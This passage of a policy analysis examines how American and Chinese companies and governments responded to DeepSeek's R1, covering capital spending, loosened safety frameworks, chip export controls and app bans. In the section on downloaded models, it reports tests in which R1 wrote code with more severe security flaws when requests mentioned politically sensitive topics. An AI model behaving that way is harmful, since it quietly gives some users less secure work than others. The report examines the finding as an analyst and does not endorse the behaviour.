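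| Company | Request | How it used R1 | What it had said before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | A close rival must not get millions of chips | Amodei argued for stronger controls in early January |
| OpenAI | More infrastructure and lighter rules | The American lead is narrowing | It made similar proposals on 13 January |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | China can build strong AI anyway | It attacked new export rules on 13 January |

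All three companies had therefore taken their positions before R1 came out. DeepSeek gave them a new argument and a larger audience. OpenAI was still using the episode shortly before the first anniversary of R1's release, when it warned that another "seismic shock" could come from China, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China*.

### Safety policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests for severe risks and which safeguards it requires before releasing a model. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to do four things if that happens:

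- confirm that the risks in the world have really changed
- say publicly that it is making an adjustment
- check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The clause would apply equally to an open-weight Chinese model with weak safeguards and to a careless American company. OpenAI did not name DeepSeek in the framework or cite R1 when announcing the change, so the change has no documented link to either.

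Anthropic had written a similar clause before R1 existed. Its safety policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI may simply have followed this example.

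Google and Meta published safety frameworks in the first week of February 2025. Both had promised in May 2024 to publish such policies in time for a Paris summit in February, so the timing alone doesn't show that they were responding to the events of late January. Google wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's strictest category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might fall outside it if a rival had already made the same capability available.

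In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. People familiar with the work blamed competition, largely from American rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors kept going. His explanation is clearer evidence that competition weakened a safety policy, but the change came a year after R1 and he did not single out DeepSeek.

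### Chinese companies

Alibaba announced on 24 February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten years. That is about $18 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Amazon planned to spend in 2025.

R1 may have had little to do with the amount Alibaba promised to spend. Its capital expenditure in the last quarter of 2024 was 31.8 billion yuan. Twelve quarters at that rate come to 382 billion, so Alibaba was promising to continue at roughly the same pace. ByteDance's plans also came first. Press reports on 22 and 23 January said it would spend around $12 billion on AI chips in 2025, though the company disputed them.

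In February, Tencent began offering DeepSeek's model through its messaging service, WeChat, which has more than a billion users. Gordon reported that telecom companies, the carmaker BYD and the appliance maker Midea also adopted DeepSeek's models. On its March earnings call, Tencent said DeepSeek's advances had helped it get more out of the chips it already owned, so it did not need to add chips as fast as it had expected. The big American buyers, by contrast, had told investors that efficiency would raise demand for chips. Tencent still planned to increase its total capital expenditure, but in November it said it would miss its spending target because it could not get enough chips.

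Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better. But on 14 February Baidu announced that it would release the weights of its next Ernie models from the end of June. Li told analysts a few days later that DeepSeek had shown how much open release could help adoption. In March Baidu launched a reasoning model at half R1's price.

Other Chinese companies released strong open-weight models during 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax's M2. Alibaba had been publishing weights since 2023, so not all of them were following DeepSeek. It argued that open models brought customers to its other services. Price competition also predated R1, as an earlier DeepSeek model had set off a round of cuts in China in May 2024.

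In early February 2025 DeepSeek stopped customers from adding money to their API accounts for almost three weeks because it lacked the server capacity to meet demand. It then offered discounts of up to 75 per cent during off-peak hours, which would help to spread use across the day. In August the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

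Moonshot had similar trouble in July 2026. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing power to meet demand.

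## What governments did

The United States wanted its export controls to cause shortages of computing power like those at Moonshot and DeepSeek. After R1's release, the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, agreed to allow them again in July, and by January 2026 was ready to license a much stronger chip. Officials mostly gave reasons for these decisions that had little to do with DeepSeek. They named the company mainly when they banned its app, while members of Congress named it in bills and reports.

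In the table, "before" means the government acted before the market fall of 27 January 2025. "Named" means officials or legislators mentioned DeepSeek when they announced the measure. "Unclear" covers everything else.

| Date | Measure | Main aim | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | US issues the AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | Slow the rival | Before |
| 17 January | China registers a national AI investment fund | Speed up its own side | Before |
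| 23 January | Trump orders an AI action plan | Speed up its own side | Before |
| 29 January | Senator Josh Hawley introduces a bill to cut AI ties with China | Slow the rival | Named |
| 30 January | Italy's privacy regulator acts against DeepSeek's app | Protect data | Named |
| 4 February | Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices | Protect data | Named |
| 11 February | EU announces its InvestAI plan | Speed up its own side | Unclear |
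| 17 February | Xi Jinping meets entrepreneurs | Speed up its own side | Liang attended |
| 9 April | US requires licences for H20 exports | Slow the rival | Unclear |
| 16 April | House committee reports on DeepSeek | Slow the rival, protect data | Named |
| 13 May | US stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosen controls | Unclear |
| 9 July | Czech government bans DeepSeek from state offices | Protect data | Named |
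| 14 July | US agrees to license H20 exports | Loosen controls | Unclear |
| 23 July | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Speed up its own side | Ordered before |
| 13 January 2026 | US eases the rules on Nvidia's H200 | Loosen controls | Unclear |
| 16 October 2026 | China drafts export controls on 23 AI technologies | Keep technology at home | Unclear |
| 19 November 2026 | US restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies | Slow the rival | Unclear |
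| 20 November 2026 | House chairmen report on Chinese open-weight models | Slow the rival, protect data | Named |

### American chip controls after R1

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before R1 came out. The rule, one of the Biden administration's last acts, applied worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule also covered some model weights and set security requirements for storing advanced chips. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it.

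Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and allied governments had protested against, and would write a replacement. The decision was not mainly about China, but for about a year it left unclear whether exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. One industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in that time, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. BIS clarified on 31 May 2026 that exporters still needed a licence to supply such subsidiaries. The requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

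R1 is more likely to have influenced the decision on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the October 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government's stated reason, according to Nvidia's filing to investors (Nvidia, 2025), was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the rule also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia's charge was eventually $4.5 billion, not $5.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction.

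The new requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it reads data from memory) or the speed of its connections to other chips. Earlier limits had concentrated on processing power, and the H20 has only about 15 per cent as much as the H100. But the H20's memory is faster, which matters for running language models because the chip must read the model's active parameters again for each new token. Reasoning models produce long answers, which require many of these reads.

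The choice of limits is therefore consistent with a response to R1, but it also fits a concern about supercomputers, which depend on fast memory and connections too. Bloomberg reported two days after the market fall that Trump's officials were discussing limits on the H20 and that the Biden administration had also considered them. R1 probably made the restriction easier to justify, but no public document shows that R1 caused it.

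Three months later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued for selling China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, so Nvidia sold few of them.

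In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much larger concession. By the measure used in US rules, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which his administration had blocked in April. That measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The H20's is about 2,400.

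BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. It had presumed it would refuse applications to export advanced AI chips to China but would now consider each one separately, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The US government would also collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, which are made in Taiwan, when they passed through the United States on their way to China.

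US officials approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals. This time the Chinese government held up the trade, to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. By November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, nearly 300 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

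The Trump administration meanwhile moved to stop Chinese companies from getting round the export limits by renting American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November that took effect four days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get one. BIS also extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. These details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

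Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. The H800s that trained V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, and the 512 chips used for R1's final runs had about 8 million. A Chinese company could therefore still repeat R1's last stage of training in a foreign data centre that had no other Chinese customers. It could also repeat V3's training there, but this would take about five months instead of two. The rule is a much greater obstacle to companies that want to train larger models or serve many customers.

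On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the US data-center chip rule, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and that they parted on friendly terms without resolving the dispute over chips.

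### What R1 showed about the controls

Critics thought R1 proved that the export controls had failed, while supporters replied that DeepSeek had bought its chips before the rules covered them. To help judge between these views, the table shows which chips DeepSeek had and when Nvidia could legally sell them. It uses estimates by SemiAnalysis, which the House Select Committee on China quoted in its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Nobody outside DeepSeek has confirmed these estimates or SemiAnalysis's other figures.

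| Chip | When Nvidia could legally sell it to China | DeepSeek's estimated stock |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until autumn 2022 | 10,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025, then under licence | 30,000 |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 |

If these estimates are right, five-sixths of DeepSeek's chips were types that had been legal to sell to China at some point. This supports the argument about delay, as does the size of the legal trade. Allen pointed out that Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year before the government closed the H800 loophole. Companies can use a chip for several years, so a rule that stopped sales in October 2023 could hardly have stopped a training run in late 2024.

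Critics could answer that a policy has also failed if it always comes too late. Nvidia designed the H800 after the US government restricted the A100, then designed the H20 after the government restricted the H800 as well. The House committee also complained about this, though it wanted stricter rules rather than none.

The critics' best evidence concerns how much DeepSeek got out of weaker chips. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about records that Nvidia had handed over. He described how Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek design its algorithms and software around the hardware, and argued that this had undermined the limits the controls were supposed to impose (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The records also repeated DeepSeek's published figure for V3's training time, so they may not be an independent check on it.

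Moolenaar and the critics agreed on the facts but drew opposite conclusions. He wanted the H200 rule enforced so strictly that sales might end altogether. He wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer, and that nothing public at the time suggested otherwise, but that the Chinese military later began using DeepSeek's models. In his view, this showed that exporters could not reliably tell civilian customers from military ones.

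Others thought the controls had made China's industry stronger. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in an interview with the newsletter AI Proem that the controls had pushed China to improve chips, packaging, memory and software together. Lim reported in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design* (2025) that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, expected to get round the controls by combining chips and using open-source designs. Ren had an obvious interest in sounding confident, but he conceded that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind American ones.

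Another possibility is that the controls were well designed but evaded. DeepSeek could not have bought H100s legally, so if it had 10,000 of them, some must have come through smugglers or intermediaries. *DeepSeek Unmasked* points to Singapore, which accounted for a large part of Nvidia's revenue although less than 2 per cent came from chips shipped there. Nvidia said this was because many customers send their invoices through Singapore. The committee also cited a case in which Singapore had charged three men over exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The charges were for deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up, which does not prove that DeepSeek received them.

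R1 was a poor test of the export controls partly because the project was so small. The committee repeated an estimate that Nvidia had made more than a million chips for the Chinese market since March 2024. Training V3 took about one five-hundredth of that number. The controls would have had to be almost perfect to prevent a project of that size. They are more likely to affect companies that need hundreds of thousands of chips or have to serve a sudden increase in users.

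This matches the shortages that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent have had since. In 2026 ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, still described hardware as a constraint on DeepSeek.

Most estimates since R1 have put the gap between four and eight months, with no clear trend. If the delay before export controls take effect fully explained R1, the gap should have widened as China's older chips aged. But the controls have never applied at full strength for long, because Chinese companies could buy H20s until April 2025, rent chips abroad until November 2026 and get some H200s in between. Beijing's own import limits make the controls' effect even harder to judge, since a Chinese company that lacks chips in late 2026 may be short of them on its own government's orders.

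The delay argument is stronger for R1 itself, because the chips DeepSeek reported using were legal when Nvidia sold them. But this doesn't show that tighter controls would have held China further back. According to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, even the House committee wanted the government to prepare for the controls to fail as well as strengthen them.

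### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Governments moved fastest on data protection. DeepSeek's app sends users' conversations to servers in China, where the law can require companies to share data with the state. On 28 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what data it collected. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. It had also forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023, so its action against DeepSeek was not necessarily about China.

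Australia imposed a narrower ban on 4 February, when its Home Affairs department told agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices. Private citizens could continue to use them. The Czech government introduced a similar ban for state offices in July, after its cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese authorities might gain access to users' data.

In the United States, the Navy warned sailors in late January not to use DeepSeek. On 31 January, Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. Members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill in February to ban it from federal devices. In December, Congress used the annual defence law to order the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

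*DeepSeek Unmasked* supplied arguments for bans like these. Security researchers had found code on DeepSeek's login page that connected it to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US government had banned from its telephone market. The committee admitted that nobody had confirmed how much data was sent this way. It also cited a finding that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85 per cent of its answers on politically sensitive topics. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee dropped the limit to sensitive topics and put the figure at "more than 85%" of DeepSeek's responses. This is a much broader claim, since most people don't ask a chatbot about those topics.

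These bans make sense for the app but not necessarily for the model, because anyone who runs R1 on their own computers sends nothing to China. India's technology minister used this distinction at the end of January, when he announced plans to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

A downloaded model can still carry other risks that a ban on the app would not prevent. Moolenaar's letter describes tests of a local copy of R1 by the security company CrowdStrike. When a request mentioned topics such as Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to write code with severe security flaws. In one case, the rate rose from about 19 to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike couldn't tell why, but it may be an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules.

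### Keeping models and knowledge apart

Some American legislators wanted to go much further than device bans. Two days after the market fall, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, as well as joint research and American investment in Chinese AI. Individuals who broke the import ban could have faced up to 20 years in prison. Critics pointed out that downloading R1 might count as importing it. The bill has not become law.

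The House committee's proposals of April 2025 were more detailed, and several resemble later policy:

- licences for chips that are good at running models, such as the H20
- controls on remote access to data centres that use American chips
- rewards for insiders who report smuggling
- a way to check the location of exported chips
- a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models

BIS told Nvidia about the H20 restriction a week before the House Select Committee published its report on DeepSeek, so the report can't have caused the restriction. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) describes the two as arriving together. The remote access rule followed nineteen months later. Legislators had been asking for such a rule for years, and the House had approved a bill on it in 2024 that the Senate did not pass, so it is hard to attribute the rule to DeepSeek.

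The report opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive who called the idea of an 18-month lead misleading and put the real lead at three months. The committee evidently wanted readers to see a small gap as a reason for tighter controls, an argument Amodei had made in January.

By 2026 Congress was worrying less about Americans chatting with DeepSeek and more about companies building on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee spent seven months investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used these models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used them for customer service, programming and taking inventory. The chairmen found that businesses chose the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and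 that the United States had no open-weight model that matched them at the same price.

The chairmen compared this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They thought models would be harder to remove because a company can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into other products. The comparison works less well for the risk of being cut off, because Huawei could stop servicing its equipment but a Chinese developer cannot take back weights that a customer has already downloaded. Developers can still stop releasing new weights or attach stricter licences to them, and the chairmen reported that some had begun using stricter licences.

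The chairmen also rejected the assumption that Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. An American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This was only one result in one field, and the chairmen were arguing for action. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, tracking where companies already used them and supporting American open models. In the headline of its page for the report, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committee accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick had hoped to do much the same to Chinese developers with American chips.

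China's government also began to guard its technology more closely. At the end of February 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. In March, other news outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. China has not published any such rule, so its extent is unknown. If the reports are accurate, the restrictions are one of the clearest official reactions to R1's success, since few people outside China would have tried to recruit or question DeepSeek's staff a few months earlier.

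On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and APIs. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, so it would not affect R1. It also offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

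A government restricts the export of a technology when it thinks foreigners would gain from having it, so these controls would have made little sense when China was far behind. R1 seems to deserve little direct credit for them, though, because they came nearly two years after its release, when several other Chinese companies had already released stronger models.

### Support for domestic AI

Trump did not immediately change policy after his "wake-up call" remark on 27 January. Four days earlier, he had ordered officials to produce a plan for American dominance in AI within 180 days. The White House published it on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. The plan, which does not name DeepSeek, proposes speeding up permits for data centres, removing regulations and exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software.

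The White House supported open-weight models, writing that they could become global standards and so had geostrategic value. R1 may have influenced this position, but such support was not new in Washington. In July 2024, before R1's release, a Commerce Department agency had advised against restricting open weights. The White House also told CAISI to examine Chinese models for signs of Communist Party censorship, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek followed two months later.

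Congress had moved in the same direction by September 2026, when it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to support low-cost American models. This response concerned cost as well as which country was ahead, since American companies already had better models than their Chinese rivals but not cheaper ones.

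Chinese officials noticed DeepSeek slightly before American politicians did. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the experts Premier Li Qiang had invited to comment on government policy. Reuters saw the invitation as a sign of DeepSeek's importance in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a report republished by Fidelity. Li's office must have chosen Liang before R1's release, perhaps because of DeepSeek's earlier model, V3.

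R1 probably earned Liang his invitation to Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs on 17 February, but the meeting had a wider purpose. Xi promised to support private companies at a time when the economy was weak. He had held a similar meeting in 2018. The heads of companies such as Huawei, Tencent and BYD also attended, but many observers paid more attention to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, than to Liang. Ma had largely disappeared from public life after the government cracked down on his businesses in 2020.

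China registered a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) three days before R1's release. In March 2025 officials announced a venture fund that they hoped would attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. That would average 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) a year, including private money, across several industries. Amazon planned to spend about 14 times that annual amount in 2025.

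Such totals leave out much of China's support for AI. The House Homeland Security Committee said that state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing allowed Chinese developers to keep prices low despite heavy losses. It also quoted an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". DeepSeek had chosen on its own to release open weights, and the government later made this a national aim.

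### The Paris summit and European investment

World leaders met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, which gave them an early chance to respond to R1 together. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. In Paris, investment got far more attention than safety. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private spending on AI in France and compared it to Stargate. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and warned Europeans against excessive regulation.

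About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text did not adequately cover national security or how global governance would work in practice.

The organisers decided to move the summit's focus away from AI safety before R1 was released. France chose the name and a broad agenda, including jobs, innovation and public services, in 2024. Trump also cancelled Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office, before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek. R1 may have strengthened the shift, since the summit began two weeks after the market fell.

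Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the summit to launch InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. Companies had pledged €150 billion of this, and €20 billion was for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. She argued that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs". R1 made that easier to believe, because a company few Europeans had heard of had nearly matched OpenAI. But the plan relied on buying far more chips than DeepSeek had used, so the Commission evidently did not conclude from R1 that Europe could catch up cheaply.

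## How well the responses fit the predictions

Many of the responses to R1 match what contest models predict for rivals who learn that they are nearly level, but most of these responses would be almost as easy to explain without DeepSeek. For each of the seven predictions, the table gives a verdict and the main relevant fact.

| Prediction | Main fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both sides raise their effort | The four largest American buyers spent 67% more in 2025, after 64% more in 2024 | Cannot be told |
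| 2. The rise is small if the gap was already small | Spending plans did not jump in early 2025 | Cannot be told |
| 3. The leader spends at least as much as the follower | Amazon planned to spend over five times Alibaba's yearly budget | Fits, but was true before R1 |
| 4. Shared news about cost does not cut spending | None of the four American companies cut its 2025 plan | Fits |
| 5. Safety effort falls | OpenAI shortened some tests and Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, with no documented link to China | Cannot be told |
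| 6. Efforts to hinder the rival grow | The US blocked the H20 chip, then allowed it and the stronger H200 | Does not fit |
| 7. Restraint is possible where the shared danger is high | In late 2026 AI companies proposed slowing down, but no agreement limits their speed | Fits in part |

### Spending

Effort rose on both sides after R1, which fits prediction 1, but it was already rising before R1. Some of the $80 billion that the American companies spent beyond their plans of early February 2025 could have been a response to R1, although they announced most of those increases months later.

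Prediction 2 depends on what American executives believed before R1. If they thought their advantage was large (a = 4 in the one-prize contest) and concluded from R1 that it was small (a = 1.25), the model predicts that they would spend 54 per cent more than the $330 billion they had planned for 2025, or about $510 billion. They actually spent about $410 billion. If they already knew that their advantage was 1.25 and concluded from R1 that it had vanished, the model predicts an increase of 1 per cent, or about $3 billion, which is too little to detect in these accounts. The figures are therefore evidence against a large, quick response, but they don't show whether there was a small one or none. Even the evidence against a large response is tentative, because companies can't get chips and build data centres as fast as they might like.

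Prediction 3 fits, but American companies also have more money and better access to chips. The Decoder reported an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Chinese companies have so few chips to buy that their budgets are weak evidence of their incentives.

The fit with prediction 4 is more informative, because the investors who sold Nvidia's shares had bet on the opposite. Tencent was a partial exception, but it too planned to raise its total spending.

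### Safety and obstruction

Prediction 5 is hard to check because AI companies do not publish comparable figures for their safety work. The best evidence is indirect. People close to both companies' decisions blamed competition, which supports the idea that close races weaken precautions. However, the competitors seem to have been mostly American.

The US both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports, which fits prediction 6 poorly. Rendall and colleagues argue that the repeated loosening shows that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government that believed China was months from a decisive advantage would be very unlikely to license the H200. But if Lutnick was right that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, selling chips was itself a way to compete, and it is less clear that the prediction failed.

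Congress behaved more as predicted, but most of its proposals have not become law. In the one-prize contest, a narrowing gap increases the follower's incentive to hinder its rival much more than the leader's. China's measures don't clearly fit this prediction either. China mainly tried to keep its own researchers and technology at home, which does little to make American development more expensive.

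### The missing comparison

To estimate what R1 changed, researchers have to compare 2025 with how the year would have gone if DeepSeek had not released it. The trend from 2024 is a poor guide to that because AI spending was already growing at a rate that nobody expected to last.

If companies had sharply revised their budgets in the weeks after 27 January and given no other reason, the timing would be evidence that they were responding to R1. But this test would miss any insiders that responded before the public alarm, as Anthropic might have, since it had noticed V3 in December.

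Comparing companies may be more useful. If competition with China drove the extra spending, companies whose models competed with DeepSeek's should have raised their budgets most. If customer demand drove it, the largest increases should have been at companies that rent computing to others. The next table applies this test to the capital expenditure figures for the four largest American buyers, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

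| Company | 2025 spending compared with the February plan | 2026 plan compared with 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +31% | +44% |
| Amazon | +28% | +72% |
| Alphabet | +21% | +120% |
| Meta | +15% | +94% |

R1 challenged Meta most directly, because Meta had been the leading supplier of open-weight models. Yet Meta exceeded its 2025 spending plan by the least, while Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies, exceeded theirs by the most. This pattern fits demand better than competition as an explanation for the extra spending. In the plans for 2026, however, Alphabet and Meta, which rely more on their own models, made the largest increases. This could be a delayed response to competition, though commentators named American companies as Meta's rivals.

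Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion. Microsoft and Amazon also supply computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of what looks like customer demand is those developers' effort to develop AI.

R1's effect on American policy is even harder to isolate, because Donald Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released the model and his government would have changed AI policy anyway. One could compare AI with Chinese technologies that produced no similar surprise, such as batteries. If R1 mattered, the new government should have tightened its rules on AI more than its rules on those technologies. Trade negotiations would complicate that comparison too, because Washington bargained over chips and rare-earth magnets together.

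Enthusiasm for a race also predated R1. Rendall and colleagues point out that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence.

### Other explanations

AI companies may have kept spending simply because they believed that more computing power would produce better models. A company with this belief would keep spending even if China fell far behind, whereas in the one-prize contest both sides would then spend less. American companies raised their budgets during the rest of 2025, although no Chinese model in Epoch AI's comparison matched OpenAI's o3 that year. This fits a belief in computing power better than a contest with China. The evidence is not decisive, because a company worried about the next Chinese release might have ignored the current scores.

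If cheaper AI were attracting more customers, we would expect evidence such as full data centres and signed contracts, and Microsoft reported both. A contest with China would give companies a reason to buy computing for research even without customers waiting to use it. The best evidence for distinguishing these explanations would be how each company divides its computing between research and customers, but companies rarely disclose this.

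People may also have used R1 to argue for what they already wanted. If so, their requests should stay the same however the gap changes, and different groups should draw opposite lessons from R1. Both happened. Nvidia wanted looser chip controls before and after R1, and Anthropic wanted tighter ones.

Anthropic has asked for much the same thing, export controls, whether the gap looked small or large. In January 2025 Amodei said that having a close rival made export controls more important. That December Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic said the United States and its allies had a substantial lead in computing and largely needed to avoid squandering it. The ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*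 compared the company's confidence to religious belief.

Chips could matter whether the gap is wide or narrow, so making the same request in either case does not prove bad faith. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wrote his essay on DeepSeek because people who had not been following AI closely were misunderstanding its costs. That is plausible, though he may also have seen a chance to win support for a policy he favoured.

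Rendall and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They doubt that China was racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at all, because they see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no Chinese statements of such an aim. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from policies that favour competition.

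This is a serious objection to treating 2025 as a contest for one prize. DeepSeek published its methods, which would be odd in a race for a decisive advantage. Chinese companies could be competing hard for customers, or for independence from American chips, without aiming at superintelligence. But the reported travel limits on AI researchers and the draft export controls of October 2026 suggest that secrecy has grown since R1. Even if the critics are right, American companies might act as if they were in such a race, because companies act on what they believe about their rivals. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might then feel compelled to join the race.

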